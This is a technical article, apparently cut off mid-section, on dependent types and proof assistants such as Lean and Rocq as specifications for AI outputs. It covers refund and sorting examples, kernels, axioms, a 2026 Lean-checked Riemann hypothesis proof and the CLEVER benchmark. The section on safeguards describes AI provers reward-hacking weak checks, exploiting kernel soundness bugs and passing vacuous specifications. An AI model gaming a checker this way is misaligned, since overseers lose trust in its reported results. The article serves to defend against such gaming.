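# Dependent types and proof assistants as a specification language for AI outputs

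## How a type can state a rule and a checker can enforce it

In programming, a type is a class of values, such as whole numbers, pieces of text or lists. A dependent type mentions a particular value, as in "list of length 3" or "payment of at most 80". Dependent types can contain rules, so programmers and mathematicians use them to write specifications, which are formal statements of what an output must satisfy. They work in a proof assistant, a program that checks formal statements and proofs written by people or AI models. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda are proof assistants built on dependent types.

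The same machinery can check what an AI system produces. The output may be a theorem, a program or a request to move money, and the proof assistant accepts it only with a proof that the rule holds. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the output or how, so it works even when the writer is a neural network whose workings nobody can follow in detail. But an output can satisfy the rule and still not be what people wanted, because the specification may differ from their intent. This difference is called the intent gap. A faithful specification allows exactly what its author wanted to allow. No proof assistant can certify that a specification is faithful, because it has no other record of the author's intent to compare it with.

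### Types that mention values

Ordinary types already catch some mistakes. In Lean, a line such as the following gives a name, a type and a value:

```lean
def price : Nat := 80
def note : String := "late delivery"
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up, and `String` is the type of texts. If a program uses a `String` such as `note` where it needs a `Nat`, the compiler rejects the program. But 80 and 120 are both of type `Nat`, so a type like `Nat` can't express a rule that permits one and forbids the other.

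Most typed languages keep types and values strictly apart: the compiler uses types before the program runs, and the program computes with values while it runs. In Lean, according to Lean's *Programming with Dependent Types*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, programs may compute types and types may contain programs. The function below, modelled on the chapter's first example, has a result type that depends on its input:

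```lean
def reply (approved : Bool) : if approved then Nat else String :=
  match approved with
  | true  => (50 : Nat)
  | false => "no refund"
```

The expression between the last colon of the first line and `:=` is the result type, and it contains `approved`. The function must return a number when `approved` is `true` and a text when it is `false`. This is a dependent function. Lean's tutorial on theorem proving gives the general form as `(a : α) → β a`, where `β` is a family of types, one for each `a`, and the function must return an element of `β a` when given `a`. If `β a` is the same type for every `a`, this is the ordinary function type `α → β`.

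A programmer can also define such a family from scratch. The stock example is the list that has its length in its type:

```lean
inductive Vect (Item : Type) : Nat → Type where
  | empty : Vect Item 0
  | add (first : Item) (rest : Vect Item k) : Vect Item (k + 1)
```

A `Vect` is either `empty`, which has length 0, or built with `add`, which puts one element in front of a `Vect` of length `k` to make one of length `k + 1`. Type theorists call `Vect` an indexed family, with length as the index. Lean's textbook shows the benefit with `zip`, a function that pairs up the elements of two lists. Given the heights of the five highest peaks in Oregon and the three highest in Denmark, Lean's ordinary `zip` for lists returns three pairs and silently drops two Oregon peaks. The version in F#, another functional language, stops the running program with an error. For `Vect`, `zip` has the type `Vect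 α n → Vect β n → Vect (α × β) n`. Both arguments must have the same length `n`, so the compiler rejects the call with five and three before the program runs. The type constrains only the lengths, so a version that paired the peaks in scrambled order would have the same type.

### Propositions as types

To put a condition on a number, such as "at most 80", into a type, Lean has to treat statements and proofs as objects. It does this by treating every proposition as a type whose elements are its proofs, so `t : p` means that `t` is a proof of `p`, just as `80 : Nat` means that 80 is a number. A false proposition is a type with no elements.

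```lean
theorem small : 50 ≤ 80 := by decide
theorem keep (p q : Prop) : p → q → p := fun hp _ => hp
```

In the first line, `small` is a proof that 50 is at most 80. `decide` is a tactic, a command that constructs a proof, in this case by computing the answer. The second line proves that if `p` holds, then if `q` holds, `p` still holds. Lean's tutorial gives this theorem as its opening example because it shows that an implication, under the new reading, is a function that turns any proof of the premise into a proof of the conclusion. `keep` takes a proof of `p` and a proof of `q` and returns the first. A statement about all numbers becomes a dependent function, which takes a number `n` and returns a proof of the claim for that `n`. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type, which a compiler for such a language has to do anyway.

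A subtype joins a value to a proof about it:

```lean
abbrev EvenNat := { n : Nat // n % 2 = 0 }
def four : EvenNat := ⟨4, by decide⟩
```

`EvenNat` is the type of numbers that leave remainder 0 on division by 2. An element of it is a pair: a number and a proof that the number is even. No such proof exists for 5, so 5 cannot be used to make an element. Lean's reference manual specifies that compiled code represents an element of a subtype exactly as it represents the bare value, because the compiler discards the proof after the checker accepts it. The proof therefore adds no overhead when the program runs.

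Program specifications usually combine the dependent function with the subtype. Lean's *Axioms*, another chapter of the manual, defines a function `nextOdd` that takes a number `k` and has the result type `{ n : Nat // n % 2 = 1 ∧ (n = k ∨ n = k + 1) }`. The result must be odd, and it must be either `k` or `k + 1`. Because the type includes `k`, it can relate the output to the input, and a programmer who always returned 1 could not complete the proof.

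### A refund that needs a proof

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent handle complaints, and its payment system issues a refund only if it receives a value of the following type.

```lean
structure Refund (paid : Nat) where
  amount : Nat
  bound  : amount ≤ paid

def ok  : Refund 80 := ⟨50, by decide⟩
def bad : Refund 80 := ⟨120, by decide⟩   -- Lean rejects this line
```

A `structure` is a record with named fields. Constructing this one requires both an amount and a proof that the amount does not exceed what the customer paid, which here is 80. For a refund of 50, the agent needs a proof of `50 ≤ 80`, and `decide` finds it. For a refund of 120, it needs a proof of `120 ≤ 80`, and `decide` stops with an error reporting that the proposition is false. As long as Lean's logic is consistent and nobody has added a false assumption, no such proof exists, so no other tactic or agent could find one.

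The type is much weaker than it looks. It contains only two numbers, so it does not specify whose order is being refunded. An agent that looks up the wrong order, finds that somebody paid 80 for it, and sends 50 to a stranger has a valid proof. An agent that refunds 50, and then another 50 when the customer complains again, also has a valid proof for each refund, because each is within the 80 paid even though they total 100. The type does not specify the currency unit either, so the proof is still correct if `paid` is in cents and the bank reads `amount` in euros.

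Some of these holes are easy to close by giving the type more to mention.

```lean
structure Order where
  customer : String
  paid     : Nat
  refunded : Nat

structure OrderRefund (o : Order) (asker : String) where
  amount : Nat
  owner  : o.customer = asker
  bound  : o.refunded + amount ≤ o.paid
```

Now the agent must supply two proofs, that the person asking placed the order and that all refunds together stay within the payment. With 50 already refunded, a second refund of 50 would need a proof of `50 + 50 ≤ 80`, which is false. The improved type still relies on a database for the `Order` record and on a login system to identify `asker` correctly. If the database updates `refunded` only overnight, two refunds on the same afternoon can both pass even if together they exceed the payment. Such unproved claims about the real system are called modelling assumptions, and Lean cannot test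 them. The shop may also want a time limit or a photograph of the broken item, and only the shop can tell whether the list of fields is complete.

### Sorting and the empty list

Putting a list of numbers in order is the textbook exercise in writing specifications. A first attempt might require the result to be in ascending order:

```lean
def emptySort (_xs : List Nat) :
    { ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) } :=
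  ⟨[], List.Pairwise.nil⟩
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` holds for a list when each element is less than or equal to every element after it. This program ignores its input and returns the empty list, which has no two elements in the wrong order. Lean accepts the program, and the proof is sound. If an AI model had been rewarded in training for getting such programs past the checker, this one would have earned the reward.

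This mistake appears even in writing that warns against loose specifications. *The Specification Spectrum*, a post about specifying what AI-written code should do, recommends testing general properties on thousands of random inputs. Its sample test for a sorting function only compares each element of the result with the next, so a function that always returned the empty list would pass on every input.

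The repair is to require the same elements as the input. *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of a Lean programming course, defines correctness with both conditions, which in slightly shortened form read:

```lean
def CorrectSort (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

For every list `xs`, the result is in order and is a permutation of `xs`. Both halves are necessary, since a program that returned its input untouched would satisfy the second alone. (The course's own explanation names the empty list as the thing that would satisfy the second half, which is wrong; the formal definition beside it is right.)

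The definition of "the same elements" must also account for repeats. If it required only that every value in one list occur in the other, a program given 2, 2, 1 could return 1, 2 and pass. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), which specifies a sorting algorithm in Rocq, describes this weaker test and limits it to lists without repeats. `Perm` excludes the incorrect output because it counts how often each element occurs.

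With `Perm` included, `CorrectSort` allows exactly one right answer for each input, because two ascending lists of numbers with the same elements in the same quantities are the same list. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a language in which a large language model writes the code for a specification and a verifier checks it. Its sorting example requires uniqueness, so the model has to show that ≤ is a total order on integers. The verifier flags the problem for data where ≤ is not a total order. This would happen with orders sorted by price, since two orders at the same price could appear in either sequence. Even for numbers, `CorrectSort` does not limit running time. A program that tried every permutation until it found an ascending one would satisfy it but would be too slow to use on a list of thirty.

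One way to check a specification is to state the rule more than once and prove the versions equivalent. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the widely used Rocq textbook Software Foundations, defines "sorted" in several ways, one comparing neighbours and others comparing any two positions, and has the reader prove that they agree. A course edition of the chapter gives the reason by quoting the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Such proofs expose slips of detail in the definitions, but they would not have exposed the missing permutation requirement, because the empty list is sorted under all of them. If the author's own idea of the task omits something, each version will omit it too.

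A statement can also fail in the opposite way, by sounding demanding but excluding nothing. The theorem "every `Refund 80` with an amount above 80 has a manager's approval" is easy to prove because no such refund exists, and the same proof would work if the shop had no managers. Logicians call such a statement vacuous. A vacuous specification either rules nothing out or holds only because its conditions can never be met.

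Sorting is a favorable example for the method in one respect, because its specification takes two lines and the program takes more. *Djinnlang* cites it as a case where the specification is shorter than the code it replaces. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for large applications, a complete specification is often longer and harder to write than the software. Which is shorter depends largely on whether the task can be described briefly without saying how to do it, which is possible for sorting but mostly not for a payroll system.

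### The kernel, `sorry` and axioms

Proof assistants are large programs, with editors, libraries, notation and tactics that search for proofs in complicated ways, but very little of this has to be correct. When a tactic succeeds, it produces a proof term, which is a complete expression in a small core language. A separate component, the kernel, computes the term's type and compares it with the theorem, and this check alone determines whether the proof is accepted. If a faulty tactic or an AI model produces a nonsensical term, the kernel rejects it. Rocq's reference manual describes the same division of labour.

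Keeping the kernel small and separate in this way is called the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?*, part of a guide to writing your own Lean checker, lists the kernel's contents: expressions and declarations, substitution of variables, rules for when two expressions count as equal, and rules for inductive definitions such as `Vect`. The list is short enough that outsiders build independent checkers and run exported proofs through them. This gives some protection against bugs in the kernel itself.

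Two features let a user get past the kernel in plain sight. The first is `sorry`, a placeholder for a proof that somebody means to write later:

```lean
def later : Refund 80 := ⟨120, sorry⟩
```

Lean compiles this line with a warning. Behind the word stands an axiom, `sorryAx`, that yields an element of any type whatever, true or false. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and users may add their own:

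```lean
axiom policy : ∀ n : Nat, n ≤ 80
def large : Refund 80 := ⟨120, policy 120⟩
```

This time Lean gives no warning. The axiom `policy` is absurd because it makes 80 the largest number, and from it one can derive a contradiction and then any statement, including 1 = 0. *Axioms*, by Lean's developers, says plainly that the system cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, but it can track them. The command `#print axioms large` lists every axiom on which `large` depends, directly or through other theorems, so the list would include `policy`. For `later`, it would include `sorryAx`. The command is worth running even when nothing looks wrong, because Lean's editor shows a check mark beside a finished theorem even if that theorem depends on another that contains `sorry`.

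Three axioms on such a list are normal, and most Lean mathematics uses them. `propext` treats logically equivalent propositions as equal, `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians identify objects they regard as the same, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. A fourth entry, `Lean.trustCompiler`, means the proof relied on running compiled code. The trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean, then includes the whole compiler. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy*, for a Lean project called L4YAML, permits only the three standard axioms and forbids `sorry` anywhere. A project can enforce such a policy automatically with a command that makes the build fail if a theorem's list of axioms changes.

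Lean's developers advise more suspicion of AI-written proofs than of a colleague's. Lean's manual divides proof attempts into honest ones, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which try to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the second class. This is partly because Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while it compiles and can redefine notation, so that a theorem's text may not mean what a reader would think. The manual describes a series of stricter checks, the last of which compares the proved statement with one that a trusted person wrote separately. It also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Every check concerns the proof's validity and depends on someone having already settled the statement's meaning.

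### One proof for all inputs, or one check for each output

`CorrectSort` begins with "for every list", so a proof of it covers lists of any length. *Specifications in Practice* proves it for insertion sort, a simple algorithm that takes the elements one at a time and inserts each at its place among those already in order. The proof is by induction. The algorithm is correct for the empty list, and each insertion into an ordered list keeps the list in order, adds one element and loses none, so the algorithm is correct for every list. The kernel checks this proof once, and the program then needs no further tests, however often it runs.

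The same chapter also verifies single results. A line with `decide` confirms, by computation alone, that sorting the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 gives a permutation of it. This proves nothing about any other list.

Which of the two is available depends on what the AI model hands over. If it writes a program, it can write a proof for all inputs alongside, and people can then run the program without consulting the model again. If the model's answers are themselves the product, as with the refund agent, the corresponding theorem would be about the neural network and everything it might ever propose. Nobody has such a theorem for a large language model, so each proposal needs its own check. A short function does this:

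```lean
def mkRefund (paid amount : Nat) : Option (Refund paid) :=
  if h : amount ≤ paid then some ⟨amount, h⟩ else none
```

The amounts are unknown until the program runs, so `mkRefund` compares them on every call. If the comparison succeeds, `h` is the proof that the constructor requires. Otherwise the function returns `none` and no refund takes place. The kernel has checked once, for all amounts, that `mkRefund` never allows an excessive refund. A programmer who wrote `paid ≤ amount` by mistake would get a type error.

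A sorting program with a proof of `CorrectSort` always returns a sorted list, whereas `mkRefund` guarantees only that no forbidden refund passes. That guarantee holds even if an agent proposes 120 every time and never helps a customer.

Proofs for all inputs also take far more work. *Programming with Dependent Types* warns that a programmer can get stuck on an ambitious type and never finish the program, and *Software Foundations* notes that two equivalent specifications can differ greatly in how hard the proof is. AI models that write proofs reduce this work, but not the work of finding out whether the statement was the right one to prove.

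### Lean, Rocq, Agda and contracts

The three proof assistants share the ideas above and differ mostly in habit and use. Nguyen, in *Type Theory with Lean*, a course chapter, describes Lean as both a proof assistant and a functional programming language, with a large mathematical library, mathlib, that attracts mathematicians and AI researchers. Rocq is older. Its best-known product is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, and Rocq users often write a program together with its proof, then extract the program into an ordinary language such as OCaml. Agda users mostly write proofs by hand as functional programs, with few tactics, and Nguyen recommends it more for teaching and experiments than for industrial work. Agda also lacks the kind of small, separate kernel that Lean and Rocq have. Specifications carry over between the three with little change. Frade, in *Verified Insertion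 Sort in Rocq*, gives the sorting function the result type `{ l' | Perm l l' & Sorted l' }`, which is the Lean subtype in different notation. A value of this type is a list `l'` with proofs that it is a permutation of the input `l` and that it is in order.

In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, the programmer instead writes an ordinary function and attaches a contract to it, with `requires` for what must hold before the call and `ensures` for what must hold after. In the University of Maryland's *Sorting*, a Dafny lesson, the function that joins two lists has an `ensures` clause that the length of the result is the sum of the two lengths. The verifier translates the program and contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to settle such formulas automatically. Often the solver needs no further help. HASLab's *Why3*, on a similar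 tool, reports that the solver easily proved all the conditions for inserting a number into a sorted list, a step for which the Lean course needs a page of proof. This automation enlarges the trusted base, because no small kernel checks a proof term afterwards, so the translation and the solver both have to be correct. When the solver fails, the programmer has to guess which hint would help. The intent gap is the same as before, since a sorting contract that mentions only order would also accept an empty list as the result.

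### From Curry to proof-carrying code

In 1934 the American logician Haskell Curry noticed that the types of certain basic functions had the same form as the axioms of a logic of implication. William Howard extended the observation to a fuller system of proofs in 1969, and logicians now call this link between types and propositions the Curry–Howard correspondence. At about the same time, the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn built Automath, a language in which a computer could check mathematical texts line by line. From the 1970s the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf developed the type theory that Agda is based on. Rocq and Lean descend from a related system, Thierry Coquand's calculus of constructions. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's manual.

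The step closest to checking an AI model's output came in 1997, when George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described a way to safely run programs from untrusted sources. A digital signature identifies a program's author, but even a trustworthy author can make mistakes. In Necula's scheme, the receiver, or code consumer, publishes a safety policy. The sender, or code producer, compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer then computes a logical formula from the machine code, called the verification condition, whose truth guarantees safety. A simple checker tests whether the attached proof proves this formula. If it does, the program can run any number of times without further safety checks. In earlier experiments with network packet filters, the one-time check took between 1 and 3 milliseconds.

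The consumer doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. Checking the proof is quick and mechanical, even though finding it may be hard. The same arrangement works unchanged when the producer is a language model.

Necula's worked example, a hand-written assembly routine that sums a list of integers for use in an ML program, also shows how much a policy can leave out. The proof establishes that the routine reads only permitted memory and returns an integer. The policy does not require that integer to be the sum, so a routine that always returned zero could also have had a valid proof.

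## The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and trust in the checker

When an AI system produces a proof of a stated theorem, the statement is the whole specification, and it may fit on one line. The most famous example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis released on November 20, 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked on it with the company's model Claude and released it. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for some inputs `s` is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would mean that the prime numbers stray very little from their average distribution.

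Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof that a person could read. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler related problem, and Claude supplied the crucial steps. He warned that his own summary of those steps "might make zero sense" and said the Lean code should settle any doubt. Since even he could not vouch for every step, confidence in the proof depended almost entirely on Lean's check.

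### What a reader still has to inspect

Alpöge's theorem has the type `RiemannHypothesis`, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that for every complex number `s`, if zeta is zero at `s`, and `s` is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of `s` is 1/2. Riemann's hypothesis has no exception for 1. Mathlib's version includes one because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib uses a filler value there. Mathlib also contains a proof that this value isn't zero, so the extra condition doesn't weaken the statement.

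The line is short only because `riemannZeta` stands for a longer definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that built the theory of this function in Mathlib. The definition uses an integral instead of the familiar sum, which diverges for most inputs. Instead of working through the definition, a reader can look at two theorems in Mathlib: the function equals the sum wherever the real part of `s` is above 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result of complex analysis, only one function away from 1 has both properties, so `riemannZeta` is Riemann's function. The project also used the wider family of L-functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard with a faulty definition.

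The reader must also check the axioms, which here are only Lean's three standard ones. The machine checks the rest of the proof, step by step. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the same division of labour for Fermat's Last Theorem, where a person has to check one short statement instead of hundreds of pages. It adds that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

When the statement is less settled, mathematicians can dispute a result even after the proof passes a checker, as happened two months earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that included an outside force. Members of the Lean community ran the proof, hundreds of thousands of lines long, through checkers they had built, and it passed. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução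 na matemática* reports that mathematicians still went on debating whether it answered the original question. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians with no part in the proof had written the statement before the proof existed, and nobody had to argue about it afterwards.

### Who checked what

On November 12, eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities addressed the same four points in a joint statement on November 21 and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

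Dozens of people compiled the code. The most detailed record comes from Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Sutherland also rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, got an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes. The result therefore did not depend on anything peculiar to Alpöge's computer.

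Sutherland tested the proof itself with several checkers. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, but five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation. Lean's official kernel had accepted each file separately by November 22, when two checks of the complete proof were still running.

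Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a useful test of the definitions because those statements probably wouldn't follow from a subtly wrong version.

The Lean code proves more than the classical Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland checked five main theorems, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the result does not cover broader classes of L-functions. The communities' certificate mentions only the classical hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and confirmed both the classical and generalised hypotheses in *Alpöge/Claude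 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a draft written to help colleagues follow the methods.

Rubinstein also checked a much shorter version of the proof, which appeared on November 25. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives its length as about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Most of the original lines were evidently unnecessary. The kernels accepted them because a kernel checks whether steps are valid, not whether they are needed.

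### The kernel's record

All of this assumes that the kernels work, but in the summer of 2026 several people found that Lean's sometimes didn't. On July 22 the developers released a fix for a soundness bug, a fault that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin had discovered it with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The damage was limited because, according to Lean's release notes, an attacker could use the bug only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone able to do that already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

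The next bug was worse, and this time the recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs gave no protection by itself. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple rule for producing numbers always leads back to 1. Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry` but exploited a gap in the kernel's treatment of certain inductive definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

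An independent kernel is supposed to catch such cases. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reasoning, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. nanoda, which is written in Rust, did not have the bug that Kumar exploited in the official C++ kernel, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof used both. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that the false result had therefore passed a double check. In August the developers fixed another soundness bug. According to Lean's notes, nanoda and the official kernel accepted the same bogus proof in that case, though the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it.

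So the usual reasoning holds better for accidents than for attacks. Two programmers seldom make the same mistake, but it happened with the August bug, perhaps because anyone writing a second kernel is likely to study the first. An attacker doesn't need the kernels to share a bug. Their source code is public, so an attacker can look for a bug in each and build one proof that exploits them all. Each additional kernel makes this harder but not impossible. Lean's developers now run a public arena that tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

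Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A fault of the kind Kumar found should therefore be impossible in them. This guarantee assumes that Lean's logic is consistent, which, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove from its own axioms if it is true. It also assumes that the compiler and processor running the checker work correctly, unless someone has verified them too. Much of mathematics and computing already relies on these assumptions, and Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong with the Riemann proof at approximately zero.

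### Safeguards against provers that game the check

AI provers have sometimes passed weak checks without proving the goal, which is a form of reward hacking. The risk grows as developers use proof checkers to train models, because rewarding a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for exploiting any weakness in the checker. In *A better Lean checker* (May 2025), Rute complained that Lean's officially supported tools could let a misleading theorem through, and called for something stronger.

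The main remedy is to take the statement out of the prover's hands. Someone else writes a target file that contains the theorem with a `sorry` in place of its proof:

```lean
theorem goal : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

The prover submits a second file with the gap filled, and a separate program compares it with the target file. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes one such program. The program takes both files in compiled form and runs their contents through the kernel again, which exposes anything that entered Lean's records without a proper check. For each item in the target, it then looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. Finished definitions must also have the same content, so a prover can't keep a theorem's wording but change what one of its words means. The program also rejects any submission that depends on an axiom outside the standard three, which excludes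 proofs that rely on running compiled code. Such proofs are risky. In October 2025, a user derived a contradiction in a test version of Lean because compiled code and the kernel computed different values for the same number.

SafeVerify doesn't recheck the libraries that a file imports, and it can't prevent hostile code from running while Lean compiles the submission, so users have to deal with both problems themselves. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool from Lean's own developers that addresses the second. The tool uses a sandbox to restrict what the submitted code can reach, then exports the finished proof for checking as a plain file with no code that could run. Users can also add nanoda as a second kernel. After the summer's bugs, Lean's release notes warned that some faults had survived the export and could make Comparator accept an invalid proof when it ran without an external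 checker.

Some developers of AI provers now build these safeguards into their systems. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) freeze everything in the file up to the start of the proof and accept a result only after Comparator passes it. When they generate new problems, another AI agent writes each theorem statement so that the prover can't choose an easier one. The prover may also prove the negation, so it can return a valid result when a statement is false. Under these rules, it still proved 669 of the 672 competition problems in PutnamBench, a standard test.

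Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, adds a second AI agent as reviewer. The reviewer recompiles the candidate proof without seeing how the first agent found it, and looks for a weakened statement, an unsupported assumption or a vacuous construction. Of 672 accepted PutnamBench proofs, 662 passed this review in the first round and ten in the second. An axiom audit can also lower a score. Without the framework, Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 software-verification tasks under the benchmark's own rules but only 89 under the strict axiom policy. The difference need not be due to cheating, since the tasks' source projects already contained lemmas that depended on `sorry` or on compiled code.

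### Proofs that nobody has read

In 1979 three computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians believe a theorem because of how colleagues have engaged with its proof, not because the proof is formally valid. Colleagues have listened to the argument, refereed it, retold it in their own words, simplified it and used it in other work, and somebody would probably have noticed a serious error along the way. A formal proof that a program is correct gets none of this attention because it is long and dull, concerns a single program, and isn't something people want to tell each other about. They concluded that such proofs could not earn the same trust as mathematical proofs.

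The 1979 argument was about software, but it applies to any proof that people won't read. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, because reading all 17 million lines at ten seconds a line would take about five and a half years nonstop. Experts accepted the result within days, although by the 1979 argument they should have withheld belief. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" while noting that no human understood it yet.

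The history of long proofs supports the experts. When Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson submitted their proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99 percent sure it was correct. More reading was unlikely to remove the remaining doubt. Hales then led a project that finished checking the proof by machine in 2014.

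The social process continued, but it moved to the parts that many proofs share, such as Mathlib's definitions and Lean's kernel. Number theorists had read and used Mathlib's definition of zeta for other purposes. By June 2026 Lean had more than 250,000 installations and over 9,000 projects that depended on it, according to slides by Lean (2026), and any of these users could have found a fault in the kernel. Hulin, Kumar and Gopinathan did for the checker roughly what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought colleagues do for a theorem. Repairing the checker benefits every proof checked with it, including those that nobody will read.

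The false Collatz disproof is better evidence for the 1979 view. Two kernels accepted it, but people who reviewed it could find the cheat, and so could Claude, according to a comment quoted in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. This case was easy because a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture invites suspicion, and Kumar had used the bug to advertise a company built on a verified checker. The same post proposes a wager that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI models. A bug buried in millions of lines, in support of a theorem that everyone expects to be true, would be far harder to spot by reading. That is a reason to put effort into better checkers, since more readers would not help much.

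Being able to read a proof still matters for understanding it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, was delighted by the result but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI had produced the proof. Mathematicians get fewer ideas for the next problem from a theorem they can only cite than from one whose proof they can follow. In a reply to Makarius on the mailing list of Isabelle, another proof assistant, Lawrence Paulson suggested that formal proofs should be readable by people as well as machines, as a complement to kernels and separate checkers. The 76,000-line version is closer to being readable, since at ten seconds a line it would take about 210 hours to read. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the problem, has rules that closely match the 1979 picture.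 A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules come from a pre-AI era.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also objected to the step from informal requirements to a formal statement, which Perlis said nobody can take by formal means. The Riemann proof barely affects this objection, because the hypothesis took one line to state formally and mathematicians had agreed on the question since 1859. Program specifications are usually longer and easier to get wrong, and far fewer people read them.

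## CLEVER and code generated from a description

People usually describe the program they want from an AI model in ordinary language. If they also want a proof, someone must first turn the description into a formal specification. When an AI model does this, researchers call it autoformalisation. Verified code generation adds a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification. In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests all of these steps in Lean. They started from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and were able to express 161 of them in Lean. They wrote a reference specification for each by hand, which took 25 minutes on average, plus 15 minutes for a colleague's review.

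### Adding two integers in four steps

Problem 53 asks for a function that adds two integers. The model sees the description but not the reference, and its first task is to write a specification of its own. A successful attempt from the original experiments was:

```lean
def generated_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  impl x y = x + y
```

Here `impl` stands for any program that takes two integers and returns an integer. The specification holds for `x` and `y` if the program returns their sum.

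The second task is to prove this specification equivalent to the reference. Slightly shortened, the reference and the theorem are:

```lean
def problem_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  impl x y - x - y = 0

theorem spec_isomorphism (impl : Int → Int → Int) :
    (∀ x y, problem_spec impl x y) ↔
    (∀ x y, generated_spec impl x y) := sorry
```

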